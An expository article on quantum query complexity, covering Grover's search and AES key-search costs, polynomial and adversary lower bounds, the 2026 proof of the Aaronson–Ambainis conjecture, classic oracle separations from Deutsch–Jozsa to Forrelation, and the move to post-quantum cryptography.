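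The same caution applies to Grover's speedup, because a real black box is a circuit that someone has designed, and a classical program may be able to exploit the design. *Opening the Black Box Inside Grover's Algorithm* (2023) argues that when the quantum and classical computers are both given the circuit, researchers can't assume a quantum advantage and have to establish it case by case.

### Searching for a 128-bit key

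Secret keys are the best-known application, because a good cipher is designed to have no structure that an attacker can use. AES-128, a widely used standard, encrypts data with a 128-bit key that the sender and receiver share. An attacker who has a piece of text and its encrypted form can test any key by encrypting the text with it. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An ordinary computer that tests a billion keys a second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average. Grover's algorithm needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ queries, which would take about 460 years at the same speed.

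An ordinary search divides evenly, so 460 computers finish it 460 times sooner than one. If k machines split N keys and run Grover's algorithm, each needs √(N/k) queries to search its N/k keys, so the search is only √k times faster. Cutting a 460-year search to one year would take about 210,000 quantum computers. Zalka proved that no other arrangement does better, even if the machines share entangled qubits. With k black boxes in use at once, T rounds of queries spread a total weight of kT over the keys instead of T, so the hybrid argument limits the displacement to at most 2T√(k/N).

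NIST, the US standards agency, built this result into its rules for ciphers meant to resist quantum computers. Its *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* sets five levels of strength. At levels 1, 3 and 5, breaking a cipher must be at least as hard as finding an AES key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. At levels 2 and 4, it must be at least as hard as finding two inputs to a hash function that give the same output.

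When NIST estimates the difficulty of key search, it limits how many gates an attacker can run one after another. Suppose the limit is D, and one query uses g gates in total, with d of them in sequence. Each machine then has time for D/d queries, so the attacker needs (π/4)² × N × d²/D² machines, which together use (π/4)² × N × g × d/D gates. For AES-128, NIST estimates the total at 2¹⁷⁰/D, compared with 2¹⁴³ gates for a classical attack.

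If D is 2⁴⁰, NIST's figure for about a year of computing on the designs it considered, the quantum attack takes 2¹³⁰ gates. That is about 8,000 times fewer than the ordinary attack, but NIST notes that each quantum gate might cost billions or trillions of times as much as a classical one. Better circuits have since lowered the constant. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) uses a leaner circuit for AES and arrives at about 2¹⁵⁷/D, which still does not offset a cost ratio in the billions. NIST's original thresholds remain in use, and *Quantum Circuit Realization and Grover Cryptanalysis of the Hybrid ARX-SPN Cipher GFSPX* (2026) applies them to a new cipher.

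Many people nevertheless concluded that quantum computers halve the strength of a key, so that AES-128 offers only 64 bits of security. In a talk to cryptographers, Jaques (2024) explained how a reader could reach this view from an early estimate that an attack needs only 2,953 qubits and about 2⁸⁶ gates. A machine with that many qubits might have seemed a year away, and the Bitcoin network computes 2⁸⁶ hashes in 36 hours. The comparison with Bitcoin is misleading because Bitcoin's machines work in parallel, while most of Grover's gates have to wait for earlier ones.

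In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* (April 2026), Valsorda repeated the calculation with a compact AES circuit, 232 gates deep, and error-corrected gates that take a microsecond each. A single machine would need around 100 million years. To finish in ten years, an attacker would need 140 trillion machines with 724 logical qubits each. Valsorda quotes NIST's advice that AES-128 should remain secure for decades, provided nobody finds a new weakness in the cipher itself. That condition is needed because an attack using such a weakness would exploit the cipher's structure, and the lower bound does not cover attacks of that kind.

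### The cost of a quadratic speedup

The lower bound has needed no correction in thirty years. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) still treats it as settled that beating Grover's algorithm requires changing the problem, for example by asking for only part of the marked item's address. Bennett and colleagues also proved a weaker bound, of order 2^(n/3), for inverting a scrambled one-to-one function. They suspected the exponent should be n/2, and Andris Ambainis proved a bound of that order in 2000.

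Expectations for the algorithm have fallen because a query takes far longer on a quantum computer. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) estimated the difference for superconducting qubits protected by the surface code, an error-correcting code for qubits on a flat grid. Each Toffoli gate uses up a specially purified quantum state, which takes about 170 microseconds to prepare. An ordinary processor does a comparable operation in a third of a nanosecond, some 500,000 times faster. For trapped ions, they expected a Toffoli gate to take about 17 milliseconds.

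Suppose a query takes time q on the quantum computer and c on the ordinary one, and the quantum algorithm makes M queries where the ordinary one makes M². The quantum computer is faster only if M exceeds q/c, so it must run for longer than q²/c to finish first. Babbush and colleagues calculated this break-even time for two examples. One is a query of 100 Toffoli gates, about as simple as they could imagine. The other is simulated annealing, a common optimization method based on random changes, applied to a problem with 512 variables.

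| Gain from running ordinary processors in parallel | 100-gate query | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 hours | 320 days |
| 1,000-fold | 100 days | 880 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 280 years | 880,000 years |

Because q is squared, making Toffoli gates 100 times faster would cut the 880 years in the table to 32 days. A larger quantum speedup would help even more. If the ordinary algorithm needed M⁴ steps, the 880,000 years would become 4.9 hours.

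Later estimates that use different assumptions are also unfavorable to quadratic speedups. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, compared one modern chip with a hypothetical quantum computer of 10,000 logical qubits. For the quantum computer to overtake the chip within about two weeks, each query could involve at most 68 elementary logical operations, too few for any useful problem. They also ruled out database search, the application in the title of Grover's paper, because reading a database into the quantum computer would be 10,000 times slower than reading it into the chip, and the chip could finish the search in that time. Grover had already remarked that the algorithm would be easier to build if the computer calculated each entry instead of fetching it from memory. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) puts the current overhead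 for Grover search at around 10¹³, so the algorithm is faster than classical search only with upwards of 10²⁶ candidates.

*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, October 2026) leaves quadratic speedups out of its catalogue of promising applications. This judgment is not fully independent of the earlier critiques, since Ryan Babbush and Matthias Troyer worked on both.

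Some researchers are trying to get more than a square root from related algorithms. In *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, Incudini and Mazzola (2026) studied how to sample low-energy arrangements of interacting magnetic spins. The usual quantum method speeds up a random walk designed for ordinary computers, and they estimate that it would break even after about 1,000 years. They replaced the walk's random moves with moves generated by a quantum simulation of the spins. Where their algorithm takes M steps, the best classical walk takes about M⁶, and the estimated break-even time falls to less than a day. This does not violate the lower bound, because the algorithm uses the forces between the spins, which a black box would hide. But the estimate relies on a long extrapolation, since they measured the classical walk's scaling on systems of only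 3 to 10 spins.

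## Query limits for every function, and whether speedups need structure

The square-root limit on search applies only to the question of whether a black box marks any item. In 1998, *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials*, by Beals, Buhrman and colleagues, gave a way to bound the number of queries a quantum algorithm needs to answer any yes-or-no question about N hidden bits. The method turns each algorithm into a polynomial whose degree depends on the number of queries.

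### Algorithms as polynomials

Before the first query, an algorithm's amplitudes do not depend on the hidden bits. A query about bit xᵢ acts on pairs of amplitudes, α and β. It swaps them if xᵢ is 1 and leaves them alone if xᵢ is 0, so the first of the pair becomes (1 − xᵢ)α + xᵢβ. Multiplying by xᵢ raises an amplitude's degree, as a polynomial in the hidden bits, by at most one. The gates between queries only add amplitudes together with fixed weights, which cannot raise the degree. After T queries, each amplitude therefore has degree at most T. The probability of answering "yes" is a sum of squared magnitudes of amplitudes, so it is a polynomial of degree at most 2T.

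The one-query test for whether two bits a and b agree is a small example. Its final amplitude for 1 is b − a, so the probability of measuring 1 is (b − a)², which simplifies to a + b − 2ab because a bit equals its own square. This polynomial has degree 2 and equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree.

Parity, the problem of deciding whether N bits contain an odd number of 1s, shows what the method can prove. Suppose an algorithm solves it with error probability at most 1/3.

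1. Average its polynomial over all ways of reordering the bits. The result depends only on k, the number of 1s, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown that it is a polynomial q(k) whose degree is no higher than before.
2. The value q(0) is at most 1/3, q(1) is at least 2/3, q(2) is at most 1/3 again, and so on up to q(N).
3. The curve therefore crosses the height 1/2 at least N times, which takes a polynomial of degree at least N.
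4. The degree is at most 2T, so T is at least N/2.

N/2 queries are also enough, because an algorithm can pair up the bits and run the agreement test on each pair. For a million bits, a quantum computer needs 500,000 queries, while a deterministic ordinary computer needs a million. Ambainis proved that most functions, like parity, need a number of quantum queries proportional to N. Wim van Dam found that N/2 + √N queries are enough to learn the whole string with good probability, so no function requires many more than N/2.

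### Adversaries and collisions

The survey *Lower Bounds on Quantum Query Complexity* describes two essentially different ways to prove such limits. One uses polynomials, and the other grew out of the hybrid argument for search. Ambainis generalized the second into the adversary method. As stated by Aaronson and Ambainis (2009) in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, the method links some inputs whose answer is "yes" to some whose answer is "no". Each input has a fraction for each position i, which is the fraction of its linked inputs that differ from it at i. When two linked inputs differ at i, the method multiplies their fractions for that position. If no such product exceeds α, a quantum algorithm needs on the order of 1/√α queries. For search, the list with no marked items is linked to each of the N lists with one marked item. At any position, the unmarked list differs from 1/N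 of its linked lists. Each marked list is linked only to the unmarked list and differs from it at the marked position, so its fraction there is 1. The product is 1/N, which gives a bound on the order of √N queries.

The collision problem asks whether a list of N numbers has no repeats or contains every number exactly twice, given that one of these is true. An ordinary computer needs about √N queries, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp found a quantum algorithm that uses about N^(1/3) queries. It looks up N^(1/3) entries, then runs Grover's algorithm to find a match for any of them. Since there are N^(1/3) possible matches, the search takes about √(N/N^(1/3)) = N^(1/3) queries. In 2002 Scott Aaronson proved that every quantum algorithm needs at least on the order of N^(1/5) queries, and Aaronson and Yaoyun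 Shi later raised the bound to N^(1/3), which matches the algorithm.

This result matters for hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint. Anyone who finds two files with the same fingerprint can pass one off as the other. With 256-bit fingerprints, N is 2²⁵⁶. If an attacker can only evaluate the hash function, finding a collision takes about 2¹²⁸ evaluations on an ordinary computer and 2⁸⁵ on a quantum one. Lengthening the fingerprint to 384 bits raises the quantum figure to about 2¹²⁸. Mark Zhandry proved a bound of the same order for distinguishing a random function, which models a real hash function more closely, from one that never repeats an output.

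Shor's algorithm solves a special case of the collision problem, in which the repeats come at regular intervals. As Aaronson explains in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, this regularity makes the problem much easier for a quantum computer but hardly any easier for an ordinary one. This suggested that exponential speedups depend on some pattern in the input. In 2002, John Watrous conjectured that such speedups are impossible for any problem where reordering the list and renaming its numbers doesn't change the answer. Aaronson and Ambainis proved this by showing that if a quantum algorithm solves such a problem with T queries, an ordinary randomized one needs at most about T⁷.

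### The largest gap without a promise

The collision problem comes with a promise that the list either has no repeats or consists entirely of pairs, which is not true of most lists. A total function is defined for every input string, so it needs no promise. Beals and colleagues proved that quantum computers never gain an exponential advantage in queries on total functions. If a quantum algorithm can compute one with T queries, an ordinary algorithm can compute it with 4,096 × T⁶ queries, without randomness or error.

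Their proof relies on a number b, the block sensitivity. This is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits that an input can have such that flipping any one group changes the answer. A quantum algorithm must be able to detect a flip of each group, much as a search must be able to detect each item, so b is at most 16T². Every input has a certificate, a set of at most b² bits whose values settle the answer. An ordinary algorithm can find the answer by reading at most b certificates, or b³ bits. Substituting 16T² for b gives a limit of 4,096 × T⁶ bits.

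Beals and colleagues suspected that the sixth-power limit was higher than necessary, since the largest gap they knew was the square from Grover's algorithm. Ambainis and five colleagues later constructed a function with a gap of nearly the fourth power. The upper limit then fell to the fourth power because of a theorem about ordinary functions, which Huang proved in 2019 in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*. The problem had been open for almost thirty years, and his argument took less than two pages.

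Huang treats the strings of n bits as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two strings that differ in one bit. An edge is red if the function gives different answers at its two ends. If the function's polynomial has degree n, there is a set of more than half the corners in which every edge between two members is red. Huang found a way to put plus and minus signs on the cube's edges so that the resulting matrix has only two eigenvalues, √n and −√n, each for half of the dimensions. Because the set contains more than half the corners, the matrix has an eigenvector with eigenvalue √n that is zero outside the set. The part of the matrix for the corners in the set therefore also has √n as an eigenvalue. No eigenvalue of that part can exceed the largest number of red edges at any corner, so some input has at least √n bits that each change the answer when flipped.

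Aaronson, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) used the adversary method in *Degree vs. Approximate Degree and Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem* to show that a quantum algorithm needs at least on the order of λ queries. The degree of a total function is therefore at most of order T². Gatis Midrijanis had shown that an ordinary algorithm never needs more queries than b times the degree. Both factors are at most of order T², so an ordinary algorithm needs at most on the order of T⁴ queries, which settled the question apart from logarithmic factors. The same bound on the degree answered an old question about networks. Suppose adding links to a network can never destroy a certain property, such as being connected. If some networks of n points have the property and others do not, a quantum computer needs at least on the order of n queries to test for it.

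Randomized algorithms, which are ordinary algorithms that flip coins, can be faster than deterministic ones, so they might have narrowed the gap with quantum algorithms. In 2020 theorists knew only that the largest gap between randomized and quantum algorithms was between the third and the fourth power. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published the answer, nearly the fourth power, among 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called this a favourite problem since 1998, when the exponent was known only to be between 2 and 6.

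*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Forty-two percent came with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the whole collection and repaired 14 others. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists eight groups of quantum results, including the query gap and exact factoring. In another of the eight, the model proved that for every operation on n qubits there is a black box that lets a quantum computer carry it out in polynomial time. Greg Kuperberg and Aaronson had posed this problem in 2007, and most researchers expected the opposite answer.

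One month earlier, *Near-Optimal Separations of Certificate Complexity from Randomized and Quantum Query Complexity* (Ambainis, Iraids and Kokainis, 2026) gave functions whose certificate size is nearly the fourth power of their quantum query count. The table shows how the limits on total functions have changed. Each number is the largest power of the quantum query count that the ordinary quantity can reach, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power.

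| Ordinary quantity | 1998 | 2020 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries by a deterministic algorithm | 2 to 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Queries by a randomized algorithm | 2 to 6 | 3 to 4 | 4 |
| Size of the certificates | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 4 |

These figures are for quantum algorithms that may err. For quantum algorithms that must always be right, the largest known gap from randomized algorithms in 2020 was a power of 1.5. *Separations Between Randomized and Exact Quantum Query Complexity for Boolean Functions* (2026) raises it to nearly 2.

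### A conjecture about influential bits

Total functions allow only polynomial speedups, while problems with a strict promise allow exponential ones. Random inputs are an intermediate case. A random string almost never satisfies the promise in Shor's algorithm. In 1998, Fortnow and Rogers asked in *Complexity Limitations on Quantum Computation* whether quantum computers still have an advantage when the oracle is random, meaning that each of its answers is an independent coin flip.

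By about 1999 theorists had a conjecture that suggested the answer was "no". It states that if a quantum algorithm makes T queries, an ordinary algorithm can estimate the quantum algorithm's probability of answering "yes" on most inputs, using a number of queries polynomial in T. The restriction to most inputs is essential. Suppose the task is to tell strings with the hidden pattern of Simon's problem, an early example of an exponential speedup, from strings that are far from having it. Almost every string falls into one of these two groups, and the quantum speedup is still exponential. But an ordinary algorithm that always answers "no pattern" is right on nearly all strings.

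Aaronson noticed around 2008 that the conjecture would follow from a statement about polynomials whose values on bit strings always lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit on such a polynomial is the squared change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture says that if the polynomial has degree d and variance v, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are.

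The bound must depend on both the variance v and the degree d. The average of N bits has degree 1, and each bit's influence is only 1/N², but the variance is also small, at 1/(4N). The majority vote of N bits has a large variance, and each bit's influence shrinks like 1/√N, but the degree grows with N. The conjecture rules out a low-degree polynomial that has large variance but depends only slightly on each bit.

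*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Physical Superintelligence, 2026) gives the polynomial 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃ as a small example. Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes the value only if x₂ is 1, and vice versa, so each has influence 0.02. Reading x₄ alone reduces the variance from 0.0725 to 0.01. If x₄ is 1, the average over the other bits is 0.7, and the true value is always within 0.2 of that.

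Aaronson and Ambainis built their classical simulation from this step.

1. Write down the polynomial for the quantum algorithm's probability of answering "yes". This takes no queries, because the polynomial depends on the algorithm and not on the input.
2. If the variance is small enough, output the average value and stop.
3. Otherwise, query a bit with large influence, substitute its value into the polynomial, and return to step 2.

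The simulation ends soon because the influences of all the bits add up to at most the degree, which is at most 2T, and each query reduces this sum, on average, by the influence of the bit it reads. As long as the variance is large, the conjecture guarantees a bit whose influence is at least a fixed power of 1/T, so on most inputs the simulation stops after polynomially many queries. The calculations between queries may take exponentially long. They have to, if factoring is hard for ordinary computers, because the quantum algorithm might ignore the input and factor a number instead.

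By 2009, Irit Dinur and colleagues had proved a weaker theorem. It guarantees a bit whose influence is exponentially small in d, which gives a simulation whose number of queries is exponential in T. Even this was informative, because for some promise problems a quantum algorithm needs only a constant number of queries while a classical algorithm needs a number that grows as a power of N.

### A failed proof and a successful one

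In November 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the full conjecture in *Quantum speedups need structure*, a 19-page paper that led to a simulation with about T¹⁸ queries. Aaronson worked through the whole paper, taking some standard facts on trust, and called it great. Paata Ivanishvili then found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, and Keller and Klein withdrew the paper.

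Over the next seven years, theorists proved the conjecture for several special kinds of polynomial. In August 2026 Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan proved the predicted limit for quantum algorithms that make their queries in a fixed number of parallel rounds. Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI's October release did not include the conjecture. On November 6 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a complete proof. Its research system, which used a non-public Anthropic model, had found the proof on the third day of a run.

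*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) showed that some bit has an influence of at least a constant times v^(5/2)/d⁶, which is about 1/d⁶ when the variance v is fixed.

- **Weights.** For each input x, assign weights to the bits so that, for any other input y, the bits where x and y differ have a total weight of at least the difference between the polynomial's values at x and y. In the four-bit example, weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 are enough at every input. For any polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1, the total weight never has to exceed a constant times d². Rohit Agarwal and Shalev Ben-David had proved this bound, and it is the only place where the degree matters.
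- **An inequality for yes-or-no functions.** If such weights can be small for most inputs with the answer "yes" and most with the answer "no", then some bit must have a large influence. This was the new ingredient. Its proof estimates the same term of a large determinant in two ways and compares the results.
- **A threshold.** To apply the inequality to a polynomial, ask whether its value is above some threshold near the average. Inputs close to the threshold need very large weights, which would ruin an inequality that depended on the worst input. Turturean's version averages over inputs, so the few with large weights do little harm.

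With this bound, the classical simulation needs at most (4T)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸) queries to come within ε of the right probability on all but a fraction δ of inputs. For ten quantum queries, with ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives about 7 × 10³⁴. The theorem therefore excludes exponential speedups but does not provide a practical way to simulate a quantum computer.

Within days, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder improved the bound in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026). Suppose a quantum algorithm solves a yes-or-no problem with T queries, and the problem's promise holds for a fraction δ of all strings. An ordinary algorithm can then be right on all but a fraction ε of the promised inputs using on the order of T⁶/(εδ)² queries. They had pursued this route for four months with ChatGPT's help but lacked an inequality like Turturean's.

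Lean verified the proof of the main theorem, including the version in Aaronson and Ambainis's original terms. Blanc, Docter and colleagues worked through the argument and published a simpler account with a less precise bound, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), on November 10. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson did not yet understand the proof but accepted the result because of the Lean certificate and the human readers. In 2019 Aaronson had relied on a personal reading and missed the flaw.

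The theorem also holds when the input bits are biased coin flips. Girish, Mittal, Nehoran and Raz had proved in *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (September 2026) that the conjecture for fair coin flips is equivalent to the conjecture for biased ones, so Turturean's proof settled both.

### What random oracles can and cannot separate

The theorem does not completely answer the Fortnow–Rogers question, which concerns running time as well as queries. The simulation makes few queries, but it may need a long computation to find an influential bit. If ordinary computers could solve #P counting problems quickly, they could do this computation quickly too. Aaronson and Ambainis concluded that using a random oracle to show that BQP contains problems too hard for ordinary computers on typical inputs would also require proving that P differs from P^#P, which nobody has done.

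Blanc and colleagues strengthened the conclusion. Proving a quantum advantage with a random oracle would also require proving that quantum computers beat ordinary ones without any oracle, at least on problems with a promise. The reverse was already known, since an advantage without an oracle implies one with a random oracle. The two questions are therefore almost equivalent, and Blanc and colleagues still list Fortnow and Rogers's question as open.

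After the announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Quantum supremacy means a quantum computer doing something that ordinary computers cannot feasibly do. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only an exponential saving in queries on yes-or-no questions about random data, and that the conjecture had already implied there was no such saving. Shor's algorithm depends on a periodic function, which is far from random, and simulations of physics and chemistry generally do not use an oracle.

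Even with a random oracle, an exponential quantum advantage is possible when the answer is more than one bit. Yamakawa and Zhandry proved this in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage without Structure* (2022) for a search problem based on an error-correcting code. A code is a collection of codewords, each a list of n symbols, chosen so that different codewords disagree in many places. The oracle assigns a random bit to every symbol, and the task is to find a codeword whose symbols are all assigned 0. Anyone can check a proposed solution with n queries.

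Finding n symbols with the bit 0 is easy, but they almost never form a codeword. An ordinary algorithm that makes polynomially many queries learns the bits of only a few symbols in each position. Yamakawa and Zhandry chose a code in which those symbols can form at most 2^(n^c) codewords, for some c below 1. Each codeword has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being a solution, so the algorithm almost certainly finds none.

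A quantum computer can easily prepare a superposition of all lists whose symbols each have the bit 0, but it must then remove the lists that are not codewords. A Fourier transform turns this into a problem about a related code, where the superposition looks like random noise that leaves about half the symbols intact. The computer adds this noise to a superposition of the related code's words. A standard decoding method can recover the noise from the sum, so the computer can erase its separate record of the noise and keep only the sum. Transforming back gives a superposition of the solutions, and measuring it gives one at random.

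The random choice explains why this result is compatible with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. If the quantum algorithm always returned the same codeword, each bit would be the answer to a yes-or-no question about the oracle. An ordinary computer could then work out the bits one at a time, but the problem is proven to be hard for ordinary computers. The quantum computer's answers must therefore be unpredictable. Yamakawa and Zhandry used this to design a test in which a quantum computer convinces an ordinary one that it has produced genuinely random bits. In 2022 they assumed that the classical simulation exists, and Turturean's theorem has since made that assumption unnecessary.

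## Oracle separations and what they are evidence for

Quantum computers get no exponential speedup on yes-or-no questions about random data, so a theorist who wants a black box that shows a large quantum advantage has to build a pattern into it. Theorists built several such black boxes between 1992 and 1994, and one of them led to a fast quantum algorithm for factoring numbers.

### Two early black boxes

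*Rapid solution of problems by quantum computation* (Deutsch and Jozsa, 1992) describes a black box holding 2N bits. The task is to pick a true statement from two options, "the bits are not all equal" and "the number of 0s is not exactly N". At least one is always true, and if both are, either is a correct answer. A classical program that must never be wrong may have to read N + 1 bits, because N equal bits could come from a constant list or from one with N 0s and N 1s.

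The quantum computer makes two queries, the first of which writes each bit beside its position, for all positions in superposition. The computer then reverses the sign of the amplitude wherever the bit is 1, and the second query erases the bits so that the paths can interfere. The overlap between the final state and the starting state is the average of the signs, which is 0 for an evenly divided list and plus or minus 1 for a constant one. A measurement that tests for the starting state therefore always rules out one of the two cases. For a million bits, a deterministic classical computer can need 500,001 queries to do the same.

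The advantage vanishes if the ordinary program may flip coins and occasionally err. It can read 20 bits at random positions. If both values appear, the first statement is true. If only one appears, the program picks the second statement, which is false only for an evenly divided list. Such a list yields 20 equal bits with probability below 1 in 500,000. Deutsch and Jozsa calculated that even a program that must always be right makes about three queries on average over randomly chosen lists. Since BPP allows small errors, their box does not separate BPP from BQP.

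Bernstein and Vazirani built the first box that does. It contains a hidden string k of n bits and, given a string x, outputs whether x and k have an odd number of 1s in common. An ordinary program needs n queries to learn k, since each answer is one bit. A quantum computer can use two queries, as before, to apply the answers as signs, and a final round of Hadamard gates then produces k.

A saving from n to 2 is too small to separate the classes, so Bernstein and Vazirani compounded it. They replaced each answer with a puzzle of the same kind whose hidden string is half as long, and repeated this until the strings were one bit long. A second function converts each hidden string into a single bit, which serves as an answer one level up. With 1,024 bits at the top, the ordinary method takes 1,024 × 512 × … × 2 queries, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶. The quantum method runs each lower level four times,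 because it must erase its intermediate results as well as compute them, for a total of 4¹⁰ queries, or about a million. Bernstein and Vazirani proved that randomized programs need roughly n^(log n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

### Simon's hidden string

Simon (1997), in *On the Power of Quantum Computation*, made the gap exponential with a problem first presented in 1994. A black box computes a function f on n-bit strings. Either all its outputs are different, or there is a hidden string s such that two different inputs give the same output if and only if they differ in exactly the positions where s has a 1. The task is to determine which case holds and to find s if it exists.

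IBM's tutorial on the algorithm uses a three-bit example in which s is 011. The eight inputs form four pairs, and because only the pairing matters, letters can stand for the outputs.

| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| 000 and 011 | A |
| 001 and 010 | B |
| 100 and 111 | C |
| 101 and 110 | D |

1. Hadamard gates turn 000 into an equal superposition of all eight strings.
2. One query writes the output beside each input. Paths with different outputs can no longer interfere, so consider those with output B, which come from 001 and 010.
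3. Hadamard gates act on the input qubits again. Each final string y now receives one contribution from 001 and one from 010. A contribution is negative if y shares an odd number of 1s with the input it came from. For 001 the sign depends on the last bit of y, and for 010 on the middle bit.
4. The contributions cancel if those two bits of y differ. A measurement therefore gives 000, 011, 100 or 111, each with probability 1/4. Outputs A, C and D lead to the same four strings.

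Every possible result shares an even number of 1s with s. If one run gives 100, the first bit of s must be 0. If another gives 111, s must have an even number of 1s, so the only nonzero string left is 011. Some runs, such as those that give 000, add no information, so finding s takes 3⅓ runs on average.

For n bits, about n runs of the quantum algorithm give enough equations to determine a candidate for s, and comparing f(00…0) with f(s) shows whether the candidate is correct. An ordinary program, even one that uses randomness, has to find two inputs with the same output. After k queries it has compared k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair rules out at most one of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible hidden strings. With 100 bits it needs on the order of 10¹⁵ queries, while the quantum computer needs about 100.

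### Shor's step to factoring

Nobody had a practical use for hidden strings of this kind. Peter Shor adapted Simon's method by replacing the bit flips with ordinary addition and the black box with an explicit arithmetic function.

To factor a number M, we choose a number a that has no factor in common with it and let f(x) be the remainder when aˣ is divided by M. For M = 15 and a = 7, the remainders 1, 7, 4, 13 repeat with period 4. Halfway through the period the remainder is 4, and its square leaves remainder 1. So 15 divides 4² − 1, which is (4 − 1) × (4 + 1), and taking the greatest common divisor of 15 with each of these two numbers gives the factors 3 and 5. The same steps work for at least half of all choices of a when M has two or more different odd prime factors, and a quick check shows whether a given choice has worked.

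The period of a large number's remainders can have hundreds of digits, so an ordinary computer cannot find it by listing them. The quantum computer evaluates f on a superposition of many values of x. In the small example, let x run from 0 to 15. The inputs with output 7 are 1, 5, 9 and 13. A Fourier transform, which replaces the last Hadamard gates in Simon's algorithm, rotates the contribution of each input x to each possible result y by xy/16 of a full circle. Successive contributions from the four inputs therefore differ by y/4 of a circle. They line up if y is a multiple of 4 and cancel otherwise, so a measurement gives 0, 4, 8 or 12. Dividing by 16 gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the denominator of 1/4 or 3/4 is the period. If the result is 0 or 8, the computer tries again. When the period does not divide the range of x evenly, the results cluster around the right fractions, and a long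 enough register lets the computer round them correctly.

The whole computation takes time polynomial in the number of digits of M. But unlike Simon's problem, Shor's has not been proved slow to solve on ordinary computers. Simon's lower bound holds because a program can learn about f only by querying it. In factoring, the formula for f is known, and a program can look for factors in some other way. Factoring has been proved to be in BQP, but the belief that it lies outside BPP rests on decades of failure to find a fast classical algorithm.

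### The ciphers that replaced the vulnerable ones

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring, and most other ways of agreeing on a key over the internet rely on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms. Shor's algorithm solves both problems. In August 2024, after a public competition that began in 2016, NIST published three standards meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM is for exchanging keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures, and the security of SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions.

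The other two depend on a problem that resembles the last step of Simon's algorithm. Running Simon's algorithm produces exact equations for the hidden string, which any computer can solve by eliminating one unknown at a time. An attacker on ML-KEM has equations with small random errors, and elimination adds these errors together until the answer can't be recovered. No one has proved that this problem is hard for a quantum computer, and the evidence is again that many people have tried to solve it without success.

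On December 2, 2026, the US government urged organizations to adopt NIST's new post-quantum cryptography standards as soon as possible. Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a discovery the government had referred to. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies now plan to convert their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. NIST designed the standards to resist quantum computers far larger than any that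 exist, and the weaknesses found with AI are another reason to use them.

### Outside the polynomial hierarchy

Simon's problem separates BQP from BPP but not from NP, since anyone who learns the hidden string s can check it with two queries. For a long time theorists could not find an oracle relative to which BQP is outside the polynomial hierarchy, or even outside AM, a class in the hierarchy's lower levels. *The Acrobatics of BQP* (Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer, 2021) describes how such an oracle was eventually found.

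In 2010 Aaronson proposed a candidate called Forrelation. The box contains two functions, f and g, which each assign +1 or −1 to every string of n bits. Either all the values are independent coin flips, or each function looks random by itself but g is correlated with the Fourier transform of f. Write N for 2ⁿ, and let x·y be the number of positions where x and y both have a 1. The correlation is then

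Φ = N^(−3/2) × the sum over all x and y of f(x) × (−1)^(x·y) × g(y),

which is close to zero for independent functions.

A quantum computer can test for this with one query. A control qubit, in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, determines whether the query is to f or g. On the 0 branch, the computer multiplies the amplitudes of an equal superposition by the values of f and then applies Hadamard gates. On the 1 branch, it only multiplies the amplitudes by the values of g. The overlap between the branches is Φ, so after one more Hadamard gate on the control qubit, measuring that qubit gives 0 with probability (1 + Φ)/2. This is 80% if Φ is 0.6 and 50% if Φ is 0. An ordinary randomized program needs at least on the order of 2^(n/2)/n queries.

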